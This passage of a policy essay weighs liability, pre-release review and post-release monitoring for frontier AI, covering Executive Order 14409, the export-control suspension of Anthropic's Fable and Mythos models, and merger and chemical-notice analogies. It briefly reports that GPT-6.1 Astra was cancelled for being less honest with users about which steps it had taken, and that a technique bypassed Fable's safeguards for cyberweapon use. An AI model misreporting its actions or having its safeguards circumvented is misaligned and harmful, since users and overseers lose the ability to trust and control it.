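Where liability works well, the regulator can set a lower standard. The companies that could do the most harm will still spend more than the standard requires because they fear having to pay for that harm, and safer companies avoid needless expense. In the bottom row, the threat of liability is too weak to change what any company does, so the standard goes back up to $86.12. The AI developer in the earlier example, which could pay for only a fifth of the harm, seems closer to the bottom row than the top.

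Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine the two even when companies can pay and victims always sue. (The *American Economic Review* carried the final version in 1990.) They considered negligence, the form of liability in which a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. The company doesn't know exactly how much care the court will demand, so it minimises

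*C(x) + A(x) × R(x)*

where *C* is the cost of precaution, *A* is the expected cost of accidents and *R* is the chance that the court will find *x* inadequate. Extra precaution saves the company money in two ways. It reduces the expected cost of accidents, and it improves the chance that the court will excuse the company if one happens.

Companies may take more care than they should when they know roughly how much a court will require, because a little extra care then greatly lowers their chance of being held liable. If they have no idea what the court will require, a little extra care hardly changes that chance, and they take too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty about the legal standard. Frontier AI is similar today, since courts have had little opportunity to decide what a careful developer does before a release.

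A legal minimum helps in that situation because it rules out the lowest standards a court might apply, which leads companies to take more care. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of precaution, because liability then leads companies to take the remaining precautions. This works only if companies face a real threat of liability, and for the largest AI harms they may not. Kolstad and colleagues suggested that regulation might have to work without liability when people suspect a harm could be catastrophic but it is so new that nobody is sure whom it affects.

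Their conclusion does not hold if companies would already take too much care, because a legal minimum then makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the argument also needs another assumption, though a mild one. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar result from a different premise, that money cannot fully compensate people who die or suffer serious injury. Negligence liability alone can therefore work badly, and combining it with regulation may be best.

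A combined system can place its checks at different stages. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes when a rule applies from when officials check compliance. A rule can govern what a company does between training and deployment, and officials can check compliance before or after deployment. Under California's framework duty, the attorney general is likely to wait until after a release to check whether the developer kept its commitments.

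Economists have not settled how to choose early rules and liability together for AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) allows for liability with a cap on what the company can pay, but leaves the joint choice to future work. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies a case where a bank receives a model before an attacker does and uses it to find and repair weaknesses in its software. Liability for a breach gives the bank a reason to use that time well. But more liability isn't always better, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on extra defence than the reduction in harm is worth. The best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it at once, depending on how much people would gain from it.

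### Is it better to catch a danger before release or during use?

Liability makes someone pay for harm, but monitoring can also end the harm sooner if the regulator notices it in time and has the model withdrawn. Monitoring is therefore a stronger alternative to early review than lawsuits alone.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $200 million. A review before release spots half of all dangerous models, and the regulator can stop the ones it spots. The review saves $100 million in expectation. (Without the power to stop a release, it would save nothing unless the developer chose to act.)

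Now suppose the regulator allows the model's release and monitors it. Monitoring catches 80% of dangerous models, each after a tenth of the harm has happened, and the developer then withdraws them. That prevents 80% of 90% of the expected loss, or $144 million. Monitoring does better here because real use exposes dangers that the review misses, and most of the harm is still to come when the regulator finds out.

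Monitoring comes too late to reduce harm that happens all at once. If a model helped an attacker shut down a power grid in an hour, withdrawing the model the next day would not restore power. Withdrawing a model that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen would not stop the outbreak either, even if the disease took months to spread, because the outbreak would no longer depend on the model.

Monitoring's advantage is also fragile when harm builds up slowly. Monitoring does worse than the review if the regulator finds out after more than 37.5% of the harm has happened, and real detection may come well after the first tenth. Monitoring also does worse if sudden harms make up more than about 31% of the expected loss.

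Using both the review and monitoring would save $172 million in the gradual case, if monitoring caught the same share of the models that the review had missed. It would probably save less in practice, because a danger that is hard to find in a test may also be hard to notice in use. None of these sums includes the cost of restricting safe models by mistake. If the review wrongly held back 5% of safe models, and each of those decisions cost $500 million in lost benefits, the expected cost would be about $25 million.

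### What changes when nobody can reverse a release?

Monitoring saves $144 million in the example only because the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once others have copied its weights. The regulator would then still learn of the danger at the same time and could warn people who might be harmed. If warnings prevented a quarter of the harm still to come, monitoring would save $36 million, while a review before publication would still save $100 million.

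| Illustration | Review before release | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual harm, developer can withdraw the model | $100 million | $144 million |
| Gradual harm, weights already public | $100 million | $0 to $36 million, depending on warnings |
| Harm comes at once | $100 million | $0 |

Much of the economic case for releasing AI early and learning from its use depends on being able to reverse the decision. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can reverse its first release, and that a withdrawn product does no further damage. They also summarise Gans's earlier argument that learning about AI's social costs through use may justify faster adoption, provided the adoption stays reversible. Neither argument applies to published weights, because a developer cannot recall them.

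A developer can keep its options open by offering the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. If the danger appeared during the first six months, monitoring could still save $144 million. The delay holds back researchers and small companies that want to run or adapt the model themselves. Hosted use may also not reveal what people could do once they had the weights and could train away the safeguards.

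*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies the general problem of regulating a technology that nobody can scale back. People learn about its dangers partly by using more of it and partly by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Using more of it risks a mistake that nobody can undo, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends a limit on how fast a company may scale up the technology, which the regulator revises as it learns more. In the model, this limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company secretly knows and however much it favours risk, and a later regulator would have no reason to abandon it.

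The speed limit works because it lets a company act on its better knowledge only by slowing down. A company can go more slowly than the limit if it sees signs of danger, which benefits society, but it cannot go faster if it thinks the limit is too strict. The result depends on officials being able to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit, which would be difficult for most AI regulators at present.

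### What if nobody understands the risks until people use the model?

Critics of early regulation argue that it forces officials to decide when they know least. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system in the real world, and calls for more attention to remedies after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as believing that the risks are real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". AEI argues that if developers with full access to their models cannot predict failures, a government programme can hardly certify a model as safe.

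AEI's point is a strong objection to certifying models as safe but a weaker one to reviewing them for danger, because a test can show that one model is dangerous even if it can't show that another is safe. The review in the example missed half of the dangerous models and still saved $100 million. If reviewers knew so little that they caught only a tenth of the dangerous models, the review would save $20 million, which might not cover its costs and the delays it caused. But $20 million is still more than monitoring could save if the harm came all at once.

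Waiting for full information can also do harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should sometimes act on interim red-team results, especially where an AI system is closely linked to others. A failure in a system that helps run critical infrastructure could spread quickly, and the damage would be done before the evidence was complete.

Time before a release is useful only if someone uses it to learn something or make the model safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In its model, safety research uses the same computing power that makes AI more capable. A delay provides little protection if safety research makes little progress during it.

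Guerreiro and colleagues propose that, when uncertainty is high, the regulator first limit the product to a small group of users, then use the evidence from that trial to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. This allows learning from use without exposing everyone. How well it works depends on how many people a trial needs to reveal the danger. Society can learn most of what it needs at little risk if a small group is enough, but if the danger would appear only after a full release, a trial reveals little and the critics are largely right.

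The answer probably depends on the risk. A trial with a few thousand ordinary customers could show how often a model gives bad medical advice, but it would include few people, if any, who wanted to build a weapon. To learn about that danger before release, a regulator has to rely on how well red-teamers can imitate a determined attacker.

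## Does advance notice help a regulator that cannot stop a release?

In the previous section's example, a review before release saved nothing if the regulator had no power to stop a dangerous model and the developer ignored the findings. The US federal government is in nearly the same position as that regulator. Since June 2026 it has invited developers to show it their most capable models early, but no statute gives it a general power to block a release. Its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI since then are the best evidence so far of how much notice helps without that power.

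### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of worries about hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, traces it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful cybersecurity capabilities. An unsigned draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to IAPP. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, though that figure comes from unnamed sources in a report by The Portland Medium.

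President Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

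*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires officials to build a classified test of what models can do in cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure.

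The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, and the public may receive it later. If a developer gave officials a model on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and everyone else on 30 April, the government would have 60 days before general release.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But this wording does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

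Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House chose not to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials did not let companies scan or photograph the document at the August briefing, so those that have seen it are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

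Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people at that briefing. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials from different parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

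The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap if the aim is to catch dangers early, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations in the weeks before launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

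In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

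The two sides disagree about the reason. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique exposed only a few simple software weaknesses. In one case Fable also wrote code to exploit a weakness, but Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published evidence against it.

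In both accounts, the government acted on a report from Amazon's researchers. The government had early access to Fable, but there is no public sign that officials learned of the technique during the tests before launch.

The legal basis was export control. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

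Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

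The essay argues that using a model probably does not count as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The regulations treat the release of source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They do so even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than object code. The government might reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation.

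Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But he notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need to settle the question.

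Export control is an awkward substitute for approval because it depends on who is using a model rather than how dangerous the model is. If Anthropic could have checked users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans without fixing anything. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so export control would be of little use once a developer had published a model's weights.

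The order still gave the government a great deal of leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls, and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Anthropic says these promises build on nearly two years of cooperation, but it made them on the day the controls ended, and the order had probably strengthened the government's position.

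### Did notice change any release?

The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch on 26 June. At their request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, instead of opening it to everyone as planned. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The advance notice and the officials' request had delayed general access by about 12 days, several weeks before the framework was finished.

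The Center for American Progress argues that these events effectively amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had first refused a request made to it. OpenAI could therefore see what might happen if it refused. But OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its ongoing work with the government, and it might have agreed without the threat. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from notice and how much from the export order.

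Officials also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capability. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman confirmed the review and stressed that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it". He called the process productive, but *OpenAI Astra* mentions no resulting change to the model or its launch.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model failed the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). A federal review might have missed this problem because the classified test measures cyber capability.

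| Model | Government's role before release | Later action | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Helped test Fable's safeguards | Export-control order, 12 June | Both offline from 12 June; Mythos back for some US users from 26 June, Fable from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Saw plans and capabilities; asked for a limited launch | Cleared a broad launch by 8 July | General access about 12 days late |
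| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model | None reported | No change reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | None reported | OpenAI cancelled it under its own standards |

There is little evidence, because there are few cases and the reviews are secret. Officials may have persuaded a company to make changes that neither side has disclosed. But on the public record, no company has clearly changed a release because of notice alone.

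### What can notice do without a veto?

When a regulator cannot delay a release, the most practical use of early information is to prepare for the model's arrival. In Gans's economic model, for example, a bank repairs its software before an attacker gets the AI model. Order 14409 gives the government some means to help real organisations do the same. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

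In the earlier example, a review with the power to stop a release saved $100 million. If officials could only warn defenders, and the warnings let them prevent a quarter of the harm from the models the review spotted, notice would save $25 million. That fraction depends heavily on the type of danger. Engineers can repair many software flaws within 30 days, but nobody could develop, test and distribute a vaccine in that time. Notice without a veto is therefore worth more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

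Notice also gives officials a chance to persuade. A private request embarrasses a company less than a public order, and the government is an important customer. Mother Jones lists OpenAI and Google among the companies with military agreements. But a company that depends on government contracts may agree to a request because it fears losing them, even if the request has little to do with safety.

Early disclosures can help with enforcement later. If a developer tells officials in May that a safeguard works and its own tests from April show otherwise, a court has much better evidence than a statement made after an accident would provide. Florida's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over claims that it knowingly released unsafe products, and a dated record of what the company knew could be decisive in a case like that. The federal framework is poorly designed for this purpose because the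 order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so a state prosecutor may never learn that a relevant document exists.

Finally, the reviews could help legislators write better laws by showing how many models raised serious concerns, how long testers needed to find them, and whether companies fixed them when asked. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether voluntary reviews are enough or some models need mandatory testing before release. Congress will struggle to answer that without the reviews' results, but the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

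### Proposals to require approval

Some researchers would give the government the power to stop a release. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of only the largest AI projects need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. This would be difficult, because regulators would have to define what makes a model ready to deploy, run reliable experiments to check that it is, exempt safe models early, keep the burden low, and stop companies from deploying without permission.

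Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on a minimum amount of experimentation. They think simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, which may also spread from one system to another. Carpenter and Ezell expect approval to become more workable as testing methods improve and experience with other kinds of AI regulation grows.

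The Fable case supports their caution. If US law had required approval in June, officials might well have granted it. Anthropic says that no tester had found a way to remove Fable's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and the government learned of Amazon's narrower technique only after the launch. A power to suspend the model would have been more useful than a power to refuse approval. The case is not evidence against requiring approval for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, since suspension would come too late for those.

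Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is statutory, transparent and fair. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. He wanted it to depend on third-party assessments and to include protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress prefers a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

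Several proposals would improve the federal reviews without requiring Congress to create a full licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and explain their decision in writing, and the developer could appeal it.

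The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

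The administration has instead pursued another voluntary arrangement. Companies that signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments may produce useful information, but none lets an auditor or an official delay a release.

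### What does advance review cost?

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a developer releases a major update every 60 days, a 30-day review would keep it waiting half the time, and a 90-day review would still be running when the next model was ready. De Mooy adds that no outsider knew when the GPT-5.6 review period began, what could extend it, or what would happen when it ended, and such uncertainty may be harder to plan around than a fixed wait.

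She would allow release by default when the review period ends. This protects companies from an agency that never decides, but a model can then be released because the agency had too few testers to finish its review. The agency could extend the review for models that raise specific concerns, as long as it had to state them.

Intervening after a release can be more disruptive than briefly delaying it. OpenAI's customers waited about 12 days for a model they had not yet used, while Anthropic's customers lost one for 19 days without warning, after some had begun to rely on it. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models the government could switch off in this way. A company might reasonably prefer a predictable review to the risk of a sudden recall, although it could still face both.

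Leaks are another danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats. Developers may also have to answer probing questions about a model's design and training data. Storage rules and access logs reduce the risk. Officials could reduce it further by testing a model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy, but the developer could then watch what they try.

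A government can keep information about a model secret and still publish the rules. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government classified its assessment methods but published technical thresholds, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. By contrast, one of Axios's sources described the AI framework's definition of a covered model as officials telling companies "you know what I mean".

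Smaller companies have particular reason to object. They don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are, as Fortune (2026) reported, while three of the largest developers commented on a draft. Smaller companies also have no say in who gets early access. The review itself may place little burden on them, since Axios's sources expected many with less advanced systems to fall outside it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and the right that wants the White House to publish the framework.

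The government could also use the partner list to favour its friends. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had approved access in early August and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the other's. There are no reports of this happening, but with a secret list it could not be ruled out. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would make favouritism harder to hide.

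A review can also create false confidence. De Mooy notes that the government could encourage participation by letting companies say that their models completed the 30-day review. Customers could easily read that as proof of safety, although the official test covers only cyber capability. Even within cybersecurity, such a statement might mean little. In the Fable case, Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", yet the department had ordered the model's withdrawal while the old ones were in place.

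Officials could limit this problem by publishing what they tested and what they found, without giving an overall verdict. A statement that testers spent 400 hours on cyberattacks and did not examine biological risks is much more informative than "approved by the government" and less useful in an advertisement. Officials would also need to keep monitoring the model after release, because someone else may find what they missed.

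### Can a government compel developers to disclose?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, but courts allow it more freedom with advertising and product information. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products or services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Outside that category, a court may apply strict scrutiny. Most laws fail this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

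A disclosure law may conflict with the First Amendment, as in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report their policies to the state attorney general, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those parts.

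An AI safety law is easier to defend than that one because it concerns the risks of a company's own product, not the company's opinion of its users' political speech. A requirement to assess catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to challenge than a requirement to report facts, such as a model's release date or its score on a hacking test, because the assessment involves judgement and experts disagree about how to make it. California's SB 53 requires both. A legislature worried about a challenge could ask for companies' tests and results, and leave the interpretation to officials. That would also make it harder for a developer to hide a weak test behind a reassuring summary.

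Trade secrets raise a separate constitutional question. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. The argument is weaker against confidential reports to an agency than against publication, so states have a reason to receive sensitive details privately, although outside researchers then cannot check them.

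The federal framework largely avoids these objections as long as it remains voluntary. A law that required approval would face a harder objection, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints (orders that stop speech before it happens), and a developer could argue that publishing a model or its answers is speech. Legion Legaltech made a related argument against the export order, claiming that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. If courts accepted such arguments, the government would probably need specific evidence that a model was dangerous before it could block a release, and it would have to get much of that evidence from the developer.

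## What happened when other industries required notice in advance?

The federal government has reviewed only a few AI models, mostly in secret. Other industries have had to give regulators information in advance for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. In the United States, companies must report large mergers before completing them, and chemical makers must report new chemicals before producing them. Drug companies and carmakers must go further and get approval before they can sell a new product.

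These cases are analogies, and none shows what would happen with AI. The merger case is the strongest evidence on control because it isolates the effect of notice. In 2001 the US government stopped requiring notice of many mergers but kept its power to challenge them.

### Mergers after the 2001 change

Before 1976, American companies that expected a legal challenge to a merger often completed it quickly and quietly. Separating the merged companies could take many years. El Paso Natural Gas, for example, bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

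The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice about a large merger, then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. The act does not change which mergers are legal, and the agencies can challenge mergers that companies did not have to report. In February 2001, an amendment raised the main reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million.

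Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change as a natural experiment. He compared mergers that no longer needed reporting with larger ones that still did. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers, because companies that compete with each other have the most to fear from an antitrust review. He found that mergers within an industry increased after 2001 among the newly exempt deals but not among the larger ones, as we would expect if the notice requirement had been deterring them.

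Wollmann's 2018 online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation* gives the yearly averages:

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers completed | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications of newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Notifications of larger mergers | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of larger mergers | 286 | 250 |

Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell by more than 90%, although the number of these mergers fell by only a quarter. The investigation figures are partly estimates, because Wollmann could not see how many unreported mergers the FTC had investigated and assumed the number matched the Department of Justice's. He estimated that the change led to about 324 extra mergers a year between companies in the same industry. When he left out deals above $150 million to make the two groups more alike, mergers within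 an industry still rose by about a fifth relative to the others. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over ten years.

The agencies could still have learned about exempt mergers from the news, but companies also began to publish less about them. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found that deals with undisclosed values increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with published values between 2001 and 2011. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing a merger could alert authorities who might otherwise miss it. His 2019 study had to leave out deals with undisclosed values, which made up about 60% of all mergers in the later sample, so it probably understated the effect.

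Stapp accepts that the threshold change increased merger activity but doubts that the study shows any harm. The industry categories are often much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies in the same category may not be rivals. The agencies also blocked too few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it, to show whether the change affected that number. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, even though those companies also saved the cost of reporting. This counts against the explanation that companies merged more simply because merging had become cheaper and less risky. Wollmann wrote that his results could not settle which threshold was best, because he had not weighed the harm against the savings.

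*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also studies this change, comparing industries that were more and less exposed to it. It too finds a shift towards mergers within an industry and towards companies that make repeated acquisitions. But it also finds a shift towards larger deals, which is harder to explain by an exemption for small deals. The pattern differs sharply between manufacturing and services.

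Wollmann's later paper on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, supplies much of the missing evidence on harm. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete only with others nearby, and a merger too small to report can leave a town with a single provider. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality. The paper covers about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of them.

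When dialysis companies reported a purchase that would have left very little local competition, the FTC made them sell clinics in nearly 90% of cases. When they didn't have to report it, the FTC almost never acted, even if the purchase created a local monopoly. After unreported purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies about $10 million, not counting what the companies would have spent on reporting.

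These results show that a legal power can be almost useless if the regulator doesn't learn in time that it should act. Notice deterred companies because they knew the merger agencies could take them to court, so the results don't show that notice works without such a power. Notice under Executive Order 14409 has no such power behind it, so it is unlikely to have an effect of this size.

Officials overseeing AI also need different information from a notice than the merger agencies did. The agencies mainly needed to learn that a deal existed, and they could then ask customers and rivals about it. Officials will usually hear about a major AI release from the news, if not from the developer. They need to know what the model can do, which they can't learn from a notice that a release is coming.

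### Chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, how the company will make it, how much it expects to produce, and who might be exposed. The company must also submit any test data it has, but the original law did not require it to test the chemical before giving notice.

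EPA estimated that most notices from chemical companies contained no test data of any kind, and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. These estimates appear in *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. Companies also had a reason to avoid testing, since they would have had to give EPA any bad results.

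EPA filled the gap by comparing each new chemical with tested chemicals of similar structure. In a 2001 study that GAO describes, the chemical company PPG Industries compared this method's predictions for certain polymers with test results. The predictions were highly accurate for effects on rainbow trout, but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth. EPA believed that its method was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but it based this belief on limited studies.

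*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that the company could go ahead if EPA raised no objection within 90 days. The company could then make more of the chemical than it had told EPA, or sell it for other purposes, without sending a new notice. EPA could prevent this by issuing a special rule for the chemical, but by 2005 it had done so for only about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted.

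EPA's reviews still reduced the risks of more than 3,500 of those chemicals, or about 11%. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after EPA said it planned to impose controls, and EPA ordered controls or testing for over 1,200 more. Some withdrawals may have had little to do with safety, because a company unsure of its market might drop a chemical rather than pay for tests.

EPA achieved far less with chemicals already on the market. About 62,000 were in use when it began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them, and had used its main power to restrict existing chemicals against only five chemicals or chemical groups. This was partly because the law let EPA hold up a new chemical when it lacked the information to judge it, but required substantial evidence of unreasonable risk before EPA could restrict an existing one. In both cases, the side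 that had to produce the evidence was at a disadvantage. This is probably the most useful lesson of the chemicals case for AI, because a legislature can decide who must produce the evidence before a model's release and who must produce it afterwards.

Like the old chemicals law, the state AI laws require developers to report on their assessments but set no minimum list of tests. Frontier developers already do much more testing than the chemical companies did, so their reports should contain more. But a law that requires companies to disclose what they find, without saying what they must look for, still rewards them for looking less carefully.

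### Chemicals since 2016

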